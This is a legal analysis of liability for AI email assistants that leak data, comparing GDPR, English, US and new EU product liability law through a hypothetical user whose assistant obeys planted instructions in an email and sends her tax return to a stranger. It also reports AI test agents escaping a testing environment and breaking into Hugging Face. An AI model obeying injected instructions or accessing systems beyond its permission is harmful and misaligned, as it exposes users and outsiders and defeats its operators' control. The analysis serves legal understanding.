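When several companies are responsible for the same damage, Article 82(4) of the GDPR makes each of them liable for all of it, so a claimant can choose the company that is easiest to sue. Under Article 82(5), a company that has paid in full can then recover from the others the part that matches their responsibility.

Under Article 82(2), a processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors, such as keeping data secure, or acted against the controller's lawful instructions. Otherwise, the controller pays all the compensation.

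A controller can remain responsible for personal data after its contract with a processor ends. In the streaming case, the service ended its contract in December 2019, and the processor promised by email to delete the users' data the next day. Instead, the processor moved the data to a test system, from which they later leaked. The German court held that the service was still responsible because it did not obtain confirmation of the deletion until February 2023. An employer that switches AI assistants should therefore ask for written proof that the old provider has deleted staff mail, including anything in the assistant's memory.

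### Suing together

A claim for a few hundred euros rarely justifies hiring a lawyer, which makes collective actions attractive. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a non-profit organisation claim compensation for people who have instructed it to, if national law allows. The regulation's recitals rule out claims for compensation without such instructions.

Since June 2023 the EU's Representative Actions Directive has also required member states to let approved organisations sue companies on behalf of consumers, including over data protection. Each country decides whether people must opt in to an action or are included unless they opt out. In Germany they must register. The consumer federation vzbv sued Meta there in December 2024 over the Facebook data, but that action can only establish whether Meta is liable. Users would then have to claim their money separately. Dutch law can include people automatically,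 and in 2025 a court in Rotterdam asked the CJEU whether the GDPR permits this.

The need to prove damage is a bigger obstacle to collective claims. A court would have to examine thousands of people one by one if each had to show his own fear or annoyance. The German Federal Court says loss of control is enough, which would mean that all claimants suffered the same harm and one court could deal with them together. The outcome of the Erfurt case may therefore determine whether collective claims over leaks are practical.

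Ana's brother might not benefit even then, because the directive protects consumers and he has never dealt with the provider. The directive also fits version B poorly, because there Ana used the assistant as an employee.

### Data protection claims in England

The UK kept Article 82 in its version of the GDPR, and UK legislation defines non-material damage to include distress. English courts are more reluctant than the German Federal Court to award compensation for loss of control alone.

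In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a consumer campaigner sued on behalf of more than four million iPhone users, claiming that Google had secretly tracked them through their web browser. He proposed £750 each, about £3 billion in all, without proving what any of them had suffered. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, holding that the Data Protection Act 1998 compensated only financial loss or distress, which a court had to assess person by person. That Act is no longer in force, so the judgment does not strictly settle the meaning of the UK GDPR, but it ended most attempts to claim for millions of people at once.

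*Farley v Paymaster* (2025) was better for claimants. A pension administrator had posted the annual statements of hundreds of Sussex police officers to out-of-date addresses. The High Court dismissed nearly all the claims because only 14 officers could show that somebody had opened the envelope. The Court of Appeal reversed this, holding that the officers did not have to prove that anyone had read the statements and that the law sets no minimum level of seriousness. But their fear of misuse had to be well founded. Ana and her brother would easily pass this test, since the stranger has the messages and has already committed fraud.

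Other English claims are less promising. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), a customer sued an electronics retailer after hackers attacked its systems. The High Court struck out his claim for misuse of private information because the retailer had not itself misused his data. It also struck out his negligence claim because data protection law already covered the retailer's duty. The first ruling might not protect the provider of an assistant, because the provider's own software, rather than a hacker, sent the email. If a court accepted that as misuse, the brother could recover for the loss of privacy itself without proving distress. Nobody seems to have tested this argument for an AI assistant.

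### What the Taskforce says about AI and negligence

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on accidental harm caused by AI. The statement does not bind the courts, but according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. Whittaker, one of the experts the drafters consulted, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the statement does not cover data protection.

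The Taskforce expects contracts to allocate most of the liability between companies. Where there is no contract, it relies mainly on negligence, which requires a duty of care, a failure to meet it, and foreseeable harm as a result. Nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, as an employer is for an employee, because the system is not a legal person. The claimant therefore has to identify an individual or company that was itself careless.

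Two of the Taskforce's conclusions, both quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, suggest different answers about whether a developer or deployer is liable for leaks caused by planted instructions. The Taskforce thinks a developer or deployer is very likely to be liable when an AI system causes harm by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. But it thinks they are unlikely to be liable when a "bad actor" misuses the system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse.

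A criminal tricked Ana's assistant, which then acted by itself. The provider would call this misuse by a bad actor, but that may not protect it from liability, because the provider could have built in a confirmation step. A claimant could use that omission whether or not the leak counts as misuse.

Model developers are better protected. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce considers it unlikely that they owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model. It compares them to knife makers, who know that some customers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misuse of an AI model can do far more damage. The Taskforce's view is also hard to apply to assistants that read email, because that use is foreseeable and the developers' own published tests show the danger. Still, a company that builds an assistant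 on somebody else's model is in a harder position than the developer, because it may be liable to its customers and unable to recover anything from the developer.

Claimants may have trouble proving why an assistant did something. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The Taskforce suggests that courts could draw conclusions against a company that kept no records. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce's final version added that it may be enough for each of several careless companies to have materially contributed to the damage. That could help a claimant when the provider and the employer both left out a safeguard. A court can reduce compensation for a user who ignored warnings, but not for a third party like the brother.

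This is of limited use to Ana and her brother because English negligence law does not compensate distress unless it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness, and it rarely covers purely financial loss such as Ana's 300 dollars. A negligence claim would be more useful if a leaked home address led to an assault. In version C, the brother probably has no data protection claim over the forwarding, so he would most likely recover nothing from Ana or the model developer.

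### What Ana and her brother could expect

In version A, Ana and her brother would both claim against the provider as controller. In an EU country, Ana could expect to recover her 300 dollars and, based on the sums above, perhaps several hundred euros for her worry about a criminal having her tax return. Her brother might get 100 to 2,500 euros. He should get more than the Facebook users because his health data leaked, but he would get nothing if the court required proof of distress and he had none. These are estimates, because no published award concerns an assistant that followed planted instructions.

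The provider's total bill depends mostly on how many people claim. If the flaw had leaked the data of all 100,000 users and each received 100 euros, the provider would owe 10 million euros. If one in a hundred claimed, it would owe 100,000 euros. Claims from relatives and colleagues whose data were in those mailboxes would add to the total, but many of these people would be hard to identify.

In version B, the brother should sue the employer, which as controller is liable for the full amount unless the exemption applies. Ana has the same right but may not want to sue her own employer. She could instead claim the full amount from the provider, but only if the provider broke one of its own duties.

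If the brother wins 1,000 euros from the employer and a court finds the provider 60 per cent responsible, the employer can recover 600 euros from the provider, unless their contract divides the loss differently.

In England the defendants would be the same and the compensation probably similar, from a few hundred pounds to perhaps £2,500. Claims of this size normally go through the small claims procedure, where winners recover very little of their legal fees. The brother would have to run the case himself or accept that a lawyer's bill could exceed the award.

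## What can the person whose data leaked recover in the United States?

Ana and her brother would have a harder time in the United States, where no general federal law gives people a right to compensation for leaked data. Congress has passed privacy laws for particular fields, but even HIPAA, the medical privacy law, does not let patients sue. A broader bill, the SECURE Data Act, had a hearing in the House in June 2026. Republicans wanted one national standard, while Democrats feared losing stronger state laws. By late September, experts thought a general law was very unlikely to pass that year, according to *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026).

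Many states have general privacy laws, and Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama will join them in 2027, but nearly all of these laws leave enforcement to state officials. Ana and her brother would therefore have to rely on older kinds of claim, which vary by state, or on a California statute that sets fixed sums for some leaks.

### Negligence

A negligence claim has much the same elements in the United States as in England, but state courts disagree about whether a company has a duty to protect people's data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), criminals stole the Social Security numbers, bank details and tax information of about 62,000 employees of a Pennsylvania hospital group and used some of the data to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's highest court held that the employer had a duty to its staff to take reasonable care of the data because it had required them to provide it and stored it on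 computers connected to the internet.

Georgia's highest court refused in 2019 to recognise a general duty to protect personal information. The case arose after a state labour department employee accidentally emailed a spreadsheet with the Social Security numbers of more than 4,000 people to about 1,000 recipients. In 2023 a federal appeals court let an employee's claim over a hack proceed under Georgia law, so such claims may have a better chance in Georgia than the 2019 decision suggests.

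Version B resembles the Pennsylvania case, although Ana's employer never asked her to keep a tax return in her work mailbox. If an assistant sends a file to the wrong person by its own misjudgement, the situation is closer to the Georgia case.

A company can also argue that it could not have foreseen a criminal's actions. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that this argument weakens as incidents with AI agents become more frequent. The argument is already weak when the criminal planted instructions for the AI to follow, because developers publish how often such attacks succeed.

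Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable. Victims would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. That inference is weaker when an assistant emails a tax return to a stranger, because careful companies can have such leaks too. A missing confirmation step is better evidence of fault.

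Many states also don't allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't follow from an injury or damage to property. The reasoning is that people should deal with such losses in their contracts. The Pennsylvania court held that this rule did not apply, because the employer's duty existed independently of any contract. But in 2018 a federal appeals court applying Illinois and Missouri law rejected claims by banks that had to cover the costs of a hack at the grocery chain Schnucks. Ana might therefore recover her 300 dollars in Pennsylvania and fail in Illinois. In version A, the provider would also argue that she has a contract and should sue under it.

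Her brother has no contract and no financial loss, and American courts seldom compensate distress alone when the defendant was merely careless. The traditional privacy claims don't fit his case either. A claim for disclosing private facts usually requires wide publicity, and the assistant told one stranger. A claim for intrusion requires an intentional intrusion, which the stranger committed but the provider did not.

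### Who can sue in a federal court

Companies can move most class actions worth more than 5 million dollars to a federal court, where the Constitution requires every claimant to have suffered a concrete harm. In the leading case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals, and had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court held that those 1,853 people could sue for damages, but that the other 6,332 could not, because the false alerts about them had stayed in TransUnion's files.

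The Court named the disclosure of private information as one of the harms that courts have traditionally recognised. It also held that a risk of future harm is not enough for damages if the risk never materialised and caused no other harm in the meantime.

Appeals courts have since applied this to leaks somewhat differently. In 2023, one in New York held that a former employee of Marsh McLennan could sue after an intruder obtained her name and Social Security number, although nobody had yet misused them. In 2025, one in Virginia let people sue an insurer if their driving licence numbers had appeared on the dark web, but not if they could only say that hackers had taken them.

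Ana has lost money to fraud, so she has a concrete harm under any of these decisions. Her brother probably does too, though the provider might cite *Hunstein* (2022) against him. In that case, a debt collector sent a mailing company details of a man's debt, including that it came from his son's medical treatment. The appeals court found no concrete harm because the information never became public. But there was no sign that anyone at the mailing company had read it, whereas a criminal chose to steal the message about the brother's illness.

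People whose data was merely exposed are in the weakest position. Users whose chats sat in 302.ai's open storage container would struggle in federal court unless they could show that someone had copied the chats. They might still be able to sue in state court, because state courts can set their own rules on who may sue, and California's are looser than the federal ones.

### California's fixed damages

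Section 1798.150 of California's Civil Code, part of the state's general privacy law, solves several of these problems. It lets Californians sue a business whose failure to keep reasonable security led to the theft or unauthorised disclosure of certain unencrypted data. They can claim statutory damages, which are set by law and do not require proof of loss.

The amount is between 107 and 799 dollars per person per incident, or the actual loss if that is greater. California raised the original range of 100 to 750 dollars for inflation in January 2025, and the next adjustment is due in January 2027. The court sets the figure based on factors such as how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, whether it was wilful, and how much money the business has. Ana would get at least her 300 dollars and at most 799.

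The statute covers leaks of a person's name together with something like a Social Security number, a passport number, a bank account number with its access code, medical information or biometric data. It also covers leaks of an email address with its password. Ana's tax return qualifies because it shows her Social Security number. It's less certain that the message about her brother qualifies. California's definition of medical information covers medical history, and treatment or diagnosis by a health professional, but unlike New York's, it doesn't mention physical condition. "He had surgery in March" is probably medical history, but "He looks terrible" probably isn't.

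The person whose data leaked must be a California resident but doesn't need to be the provider's customer. The law also doesn't require a hacker to have broken into the provider's servers. Since 2024 some federal judges in California have allowed claims over tracking software that sent data to advertisers, because the statute includes the word "disclosure". If other courts agree, the statute should also cover an assistant that shares data through its own misjudgement.

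A person must give the business 30 days' written notice before claiming the fixed sums. If the business cures the violation in that time and promises in writing that there will be no more violations, it doesn't owe those sums. But the law now provides that improving security after a breach does not cure that breach, and it is hard to see how a provider could cure the theft of a tax return. Someone who claims only actual financial loss doesn't have to give notice.

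If all 100,000 users in version A were Californian and a stranger took covered data from every mailbox, the provider would owe between 10.7 million and 79.9 million dollars. Their subscriptions bring in 24 million dollars a year, so that is about 5 to 40 months of revenue. If the stranger had reached only 1,000 of the mailboxes, the provider would owe between 107,000 and 799,000 dollars, because users whose data wasn't taken have no claim.

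The law mainly covers businesses with annual revenue above $26.625 million. A provider whose only income came from these subscriptions would fall just below that limit and would owe nothing under this section unless it also traded in personal data on a large scale.

Big cases usually end in settlements for much less than the statutory sums. After a 2021 breach, T-Mobile agreed to pay 350 million dollars for about 76.6 million people, or less than 5 dollars each. People without proof of loss could claim 25 dollars, or 100 if they lived in California. The fixed damages gave Californians a stronger bargaining position, but their payment was still far below the statutory maximum, which is now 799 dollars.

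In version B, Ana's employer would be the main defendant if it is a large enough business. Employees have had full rights under the law since 2023. The provider would argue that it only handles data for the employer. In 2021 a federal judge rejected that argument at an early stage of a case against Blackbaud, which stores data for charities and schools, and let claims proceed because Blackbaud was plausibly a "business" in its own right.

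### Broken promises about privacy

Ana might also have a claim for breach of contract if the provider's terms or privacy policy promised reasonable security, though courts disagree about whether a privacy policy is part of the contract. A common measure of damages is the difference in value between the service she paid for and the one she received. If a court decided that proper security was worth a tenth of her subscription, she would get 24 dollars for the year.

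California's Unfair Competition Law also requires private claimants to have lost money or property, and they can get only what the company took from them and a court order to stop the practice. Ana might recover part of the subscription price, but not the 300 dollars, which went to the stranger. Her brother paid the provider nothing, so he probably can't sue under this law. Many providers' terms also require arbitration or forbid class actions, which can stop a claim like Ana's before any court hears it.

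### Wiretap laws

Wiretap laws appeal to claimants' lawyers because they allow much larger awards. Under the federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act, a victim can receive $10,000 or more without proving loss. California's law generally requires the consent of everyone in the conversation and provides $5,000 per violation, so 100,000 users with one violation each would be owed $500 million.

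These laws fit leaks poorly. The federal law punishes intentionally intercepting messages in transit, but Ana's assistant forwarded messages that were already in her mailbox, and the provider did not intend it to. A related law, the Stored Communications Act, covers stored mail. But it prohibits email services from "knowingly" disclosing it, and a company doesn't know it is disclosing anything when a stranger tricks its assistant.

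The brother may have a better wiretap claim about the assistant reading his message than about the leak. He never agreed to let a company's software read what he wrote to his sister. In 2013 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims that Google had unlawfully scanned emails sent to Gmail by people who did not use it. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), another judge let a California claim proceed over a Google AI tool that listened to customer service calls, because Google could allegedly use the contents of the calls for its own purposes. Neither ruling decided whether Google had broken the law. If the argument succeeded, the brother could have sued the provider even if nothing had leaked.

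### Suits over sharing that the company intended

The 2026 privacy suits against AI providers are mostly about this kind of deliberate conduct. A ChatGPT user in California accuses OpenAI of disclosing her queries to Meta and Google. IBTimes UK reports on a class action under federal and California wiretap laws over data sent to Meta. In September two other users sued, alleging that OpenAI misled them about outside contractors who review millions of chats (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

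OpenAI's main defence is consent. In August it asked a federal judge in San Diego to dismiss the case about Meta and Google, arguing that its terms and privacy policy "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). The judge does not appear to have ruled yet.

Consent is a serious defence, but the federal appeals court for California has made it harder to win. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), the court revived a case about data from the Chrome browser and told the lower court to ask what a reasonable user would have understood from Google's disclosures. A user might agree to let a company share data with "third parties" without expecting an advertising company to receive their questions about an illness.

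Consent is also harder to establish for children. In October 2026, a parent sued on behalf of two children aged 12 and 16, arguing that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors under California law. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on this argument.

These suits are of little help with leaks because they are about whether the user permitted the company to send data to an advertiser. When a stranger steals data through an assistant, nobody thinks the user agreed to that, so the parties argue about whether the company was careful enough. A warning in the terms that the assistant makes mistakes might weaken Ana's claim, but not her brother's.

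As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have ruled on a leak caused by planted instructions.

### Can a company argue that the AI acted by itself?

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing in defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the wording.

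AB 316 removes a defence but does not create a claim, so Ana must still prove negligence or bring her case under some other law. The provider may argue that its conduct did not cause the loss, that the loss was not foreseeable, or that somebody else was at fault.

The forbidden argument may be difficult to separate from the permitted ones. "The assistant decided to send the email, so we are not responsible" is clearly forbidden. "Nobody could have predicted that the assistant would send the email" relies on much the same facts, but it is an argument about foreseeability, so courts will probably have to allow it.

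The argument about other people's fault may reduce what victims recover by more. In California, a defendant usually pays only its own share of damages for distress. If a jury awarded the brother 1,000 dollars for negligence and put 70 per cent of the fault on the unknown stranger, the provider would owe him 300 dollars and he would never recover the rest. For Ana's financial loss, however, each defendant at fault can be liable for the full amount. Under the GDPR, the brother could collect all of his damages from one company.

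The word "used" also matters in version C. Ana installed the assistant and left it on its default settings, so if her brother sued her, she couldn't claim that it had acted by itself. She would have to argue that she was no more careless than other people who install free software. That argument seems fairly good as long as few users understand the danger.

### What public authorities can do

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive security practices, but individuals can't sue under its main statute. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on such practices, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made refunds harder to win in court. It relies mostly on settlements, which often put a company under supervision for 20 years and make later violations expensive.

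Victims sometimes receive money. The FTC accused Ring, which makes home security cameras, of letting employees watch customers' private videos and failing to stop hackers from taking over accounts. In 2023 Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. In 2024 the FTC sent about $5.6 million to some 117,000 customers, or about $48 each.

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The agency has not described the conduct it is investigating, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), so the investigation may not involve leaked mail.

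State attorneys general have been more active. Florida sued OpenAI in June under the state's consumer protection law, mainly over dangerous advice from ChatGPT (EPIC, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued in October, making many of the same accusations that states had made against Meta.

In California, the attorney general can seek up to 2,500 dollars for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted one violation for each of the 100,000 users in version A, the maximum would be 250 million dollars, more than three times the highest figure under section 1798.150. Judges have wide discretion and rarely come close to the maximum, and the penalties go to public funds. Still, the threat of such a suit may influence a provider more than anything Ana could do alone.

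### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most prominent American litigation about AI agents concerns a developer whose own agents harmed outsiders. In July 2026, about 700 agents running on OpenAI's test models escaped a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test and had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

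Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue, but on 29 September a non-profit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law and the Unfair Competition Law, and relies on AB 316 to block the defence that the agents acted on their own. The injury it claims is the dozens of hours its staff spent on the incident. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access and is not asking for damages.

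California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company misled the public about safety and that its testing is a public nuisance. He seeks penalties, restitution and changes to its practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In a separate suit, Public Citizen and three other groups seek court orders against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX (Platkin LLP, 2026, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*).

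None of these suits is likely to compensate anyone whose data the agents reached. Bonta says OpenAI's agents also entered other organisations' systems, and some reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. Those employees are in much the same position as Ana's brother, since they never dealt with OpenAI. They may be worse off in federal court if nobody has misused the records.

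The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional unauthorised access to computers, but no court has decided whose intent counts when an AI system breaks in without instructions. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests that deliberately avoiding the facts could be enough to establish intent, for instance if a company ignored earlier warnings or disabled safety controls. The law firm thinks intent would be difficult to prove without such evidence.

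A ruling from August 2026 may help providers further. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI browser shops on Amazon for its users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes how the federal appeals court for California lifted an order against Perplexity. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief supporting that outcome, the court thought Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the user does so with the help of Perplexity's tool. A provider might use the same reasoning to argue that Ana, not the company, sent her tax return. That argument would be weak, since Perplexity's users had asked it to shop, while Ana never asked for the email.

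The Act fits the stranger much better, because he intended to get into Ana's mailbox. But a private claimant usually needs at least 5,000 dollars in losses of certain kinds, such as the cost of investigating the intrusion. Ana lost 300 dollars to fraud, and she would still have to find the stranger.

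## Does product liability reach the maker of the assistant?

The claims discussed so far for Ana and her brother all depend in some way on how careful the company was. Product liability doesn't, at least in Europe. Under what lawyers call strict liability, the maker of a defective product has to pay for the harm the defect causes, even if it took every precaution. Ana would have to prove that the assistant was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

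One justification for holding the maker liable is that it can spread the cost. Suppose a flaw in version A costs 1,000 of the 100,000 users 300 dollars each, or 300,000 dollars in total. The maker could cover this by charging every user 25 cents more a month for a year. Without liability, each of the 1,000 affected users would lose more than the price of a year's subscription.

European countries have had common rules on product liability since 1985, but the old directive was aimed at physical goods, and lawyers never agreed on whether it covered software. Directive 2024/2853 replaces it for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

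### What the new directive offers Ana

Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists software as a product. Under Recital 13, this applies whether the software sits on a device or runs in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. So the directive covers an assistant that staff use only through a web browser, but the Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't.

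The directive does not treat information as a product, which could cause arguments about an assistant that gives bad tax advice. Ana's case is different because her assistant sent an email, which is something the software did rather than bad information it gave her.

If another company trained the model, the model is a component of the assistant, and Ana can claim the full amount from either company. The model developer has a defence if the fault lies in the assistant's overall design. It would argue that any model sometimes obeys a planted instruction, and that the provider should have added a confirmation step. The provider cannot defend itself by blaming the model, because it is liable for the components it chose to build in.

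A manufacturer doesn't become responsible for another company's add-on merely by making it technically possible to connect one or by recommending certain brands. If Ana installed a malicious add-on from an open marketplace, she might have a claim only against whoever made it.

Her employer in version B is normally not a manufacturer, although data protection law would probably treat it as the controller. It could become a manufacturer if it substantially modified the assistant outside the provider's control and put the modified version into service.

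A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Three points in the recitals help Ana here:

- A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that the assistant may make mistakes would not protect the provider.
- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.
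- A cybersecurity weakness can itself be a defect.

The provider would answer that nobody is entitled to expect a perfect assistant. Article 7 partly supports this, since a product isn't defective just because a better one exists. A model that resists fewer attacks than its successor is therefore not automatically defective. But people who buy an email assistant can surely expect it not to send their tax return to a stranger who asks for it. Ana's strongest evidence is again the missing confirmation step. Here she would use it to show that the product was defective, and wouldn't have to show that anyone was careless in leaving it out.

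Under the directive, the stranger's crime does not reduce the provider's liability. Recital 55 gives a nearly identical example, in which a third party exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. In California, by contrast, the provider would usually owe the brother only its own share of his damages for distress. A court applying the directive could reduce Ana's compensation if she was careless, for instance by not installing an update that would have prevented the leak.

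Manufacturers usually escape liability for defects that arise after a product goes on sale. They can't use this defence for software that they still control, and a provider controls an assistant for as long as it can update it. The provider is also liable if the product is defective because it lacks a security update needed to keep it safe. Article 15 forbids the provider from limiting this liability in its terms of service.

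### Proving the defect

Ana cannot inspect how the assistant works, but under Article 9 a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible. If the provider doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. The Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements will probably supply some of these rules once they apply.

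The court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and Ana shows that they are likely. Under Recital 48, she does not have to explain how the AI system works to show this difficulty. The provider can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

National laws may make this easier or harder. The Finnish and Swedish proposals describe the "excessive difficulties" in less demanding terms, which could let more claimants use the presumption, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The law firm doubts whether the directive allows that, since it generally forbids member states to adopt stricter or more lenient rules. Inside Privacy reports that a Danish court could order a company to compile new documents from information it already has, while a Finnish court could only decide how the company presents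 existing evidence. That difference matters for an assistant, because a judge may not be able to interpret a language model's raw logs.

### The damage that counts

All this would make a strong claim if the law covered the kind of loss a leak usually causes. Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Recital 20 distinguishes destroyed or corrupted data from leaked data, and under recital 24, financial loss alone and privacy infringements should not "by themselves trigger liability".

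The table applies this to what happened to Ana and her brother, and to some things that might have happened.

| Loss | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's 300 dollars | No | Financial loss that doesn't follow from an injury or damaged property |
| Ana's worry about the stranger | No | Distress that no doctor has recognised as an illness |
| The brother's loss of privacy | No | Privacy infringement by itself |
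| An anxiety disorder that a doctor diagnoses in the brother after the leak | Probably | Medically recognised harm to psychological health |
| Private emails that the assistant also deleted | Yes, unless Ana can restore them for free | Destruction of data |
| An assault by someone who got Ana's address from the assistant | Yes, in principle | Personal injury |

Oddly, the provider owes Ana nothing under the directive if the stranger copies her tax return and steals from her, but she can claim the cost of recovering her family photographs if the planted instructions also make the assistant delete them.

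Version B is narrower still. Article 6 excludes data used for professional purposes, and recital 22 extends the exclusion to data used only partly for work. Ana's private photographs might qualify even if they were in her work mailbox, but her employer's files would not. The rule for property is more generous, since it excludes only property used exclusively for work.

The most promising claim after a leak is for psychological harm. Recital 21 requires harm that a doctor has certified, that affects the victim's general state of health and that could require treatment. If the brother became depressed because a stranger knew about his illness, he could claim for therapy and lost income, and for his suffering if national law compensates it.

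The provider would object that the user's real complaint is a privacy infringement, which recital 24 excludes. The better answer is that the recital excludes only privacy infringements "by themselves", and an illness is a further harm. The provider could also object that product safety means protecting health and property, and that an assistant that leaks data threatens neither. This is harder to dismiss, because recital 30 explains the test of defectiveness in those terms. But the directive now counts psychological illness as personal injury and cybersecurity weaknesses as possible defects, so a court could reasonably find an assistant defective if such a weakness makes a user psychologically ill.

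Causation would also be hard to prove. A court presumes the causal link if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, but most people whose data leak don't become ill. A court can also presume the link if it is excessively difficult to prove, but the brother would still have to show that the leak was a likely cause of his illness. His health problems before the leak give the provider another explanation.

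The directive doesn't affect his right to compensation under the GDPR, which is the better claim for Ana and her brother in version A. The directive's failure to cover this loss matters most when the company that made the software never handled the data, because the GDPR doesn't apply to that company.

### Can the maker say that nobody knew?

Under the development risk defence in Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is based on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the company itself knew. The test can apply for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so a provider that keeps updating its assistant also has to keep up with the research.

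The defence for defects that nobody could discover should not protect the maker when planted instructions cause a leak, because that defect is well known, even though it is hard to remove.

The German Federal Court of Justice made that distinction in 1995, in a case about a child hurt by an exploding bottle of mineral water. The company argued that no available test could have found the tiny crack in that particular bottle. The court held that the defence did not apply, because the industry knew that reused bottles could have such cracks. An assistant's provider is in much the same position, because it can't tell which email will fool the model but knows that some will.

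A provider might still avoid liability if, after the leak, researchers discovered an entirely new way to extract data from an assistant. Even then, it would matter whether the leak came from that new method or from the old problem that the assistant could send private files to anyone without asking.

Member states may keep or introduce exceptions to the defence under certain conditions. Inside Privacy lists nine countries that keep the defence, some with exceptions for particular products: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Finland's draft leaves it out, as Finnish law has long done. The exceptions Reed Smith describes in Germany and Hungary are for genetic engineering and medicines, so they do not affect AI assistants.

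### Where and when the new rules apply

Governments have to write a directive's rules into national law, and at least four had done so by early December 2026. According to Reed Smith, Hungary's parliament adopted its law in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed the next summer. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed a law in October covering apps, cloud services and AI systems.

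Other countries will be late. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Sweden's new law would start on 1 January 2027, about three weeks after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). In August, Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

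If Ana lives in a country that is late in implementing the directive, she can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Her court must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as it can, which might help if that law doesn't clearly exclude software. Otherwise she could try to claim compensation from the state for its delay, though this is unlikely to be worth the effort for a few deleted photographs.

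Within the United Kingdom, Northern Ireland has to implement the directive by the same date, as CMS's *Transposition Time* notes. Great Britain keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the old European rules. It is doubtful whether that Act covers standalone software, and it doesn't compensate privacy losses either.

A correction to the directive's text settled that the new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while older products stay under the old rules. For a kettle, the rules depend on when that particular kettle first went on sale. A cloud assistant changes every few weeks and has no separate copy for each customer, so if the provider launched it in March 2026 and Ana subscribes in January 2027, it is unclear whether her assistant is an old product or a new one.

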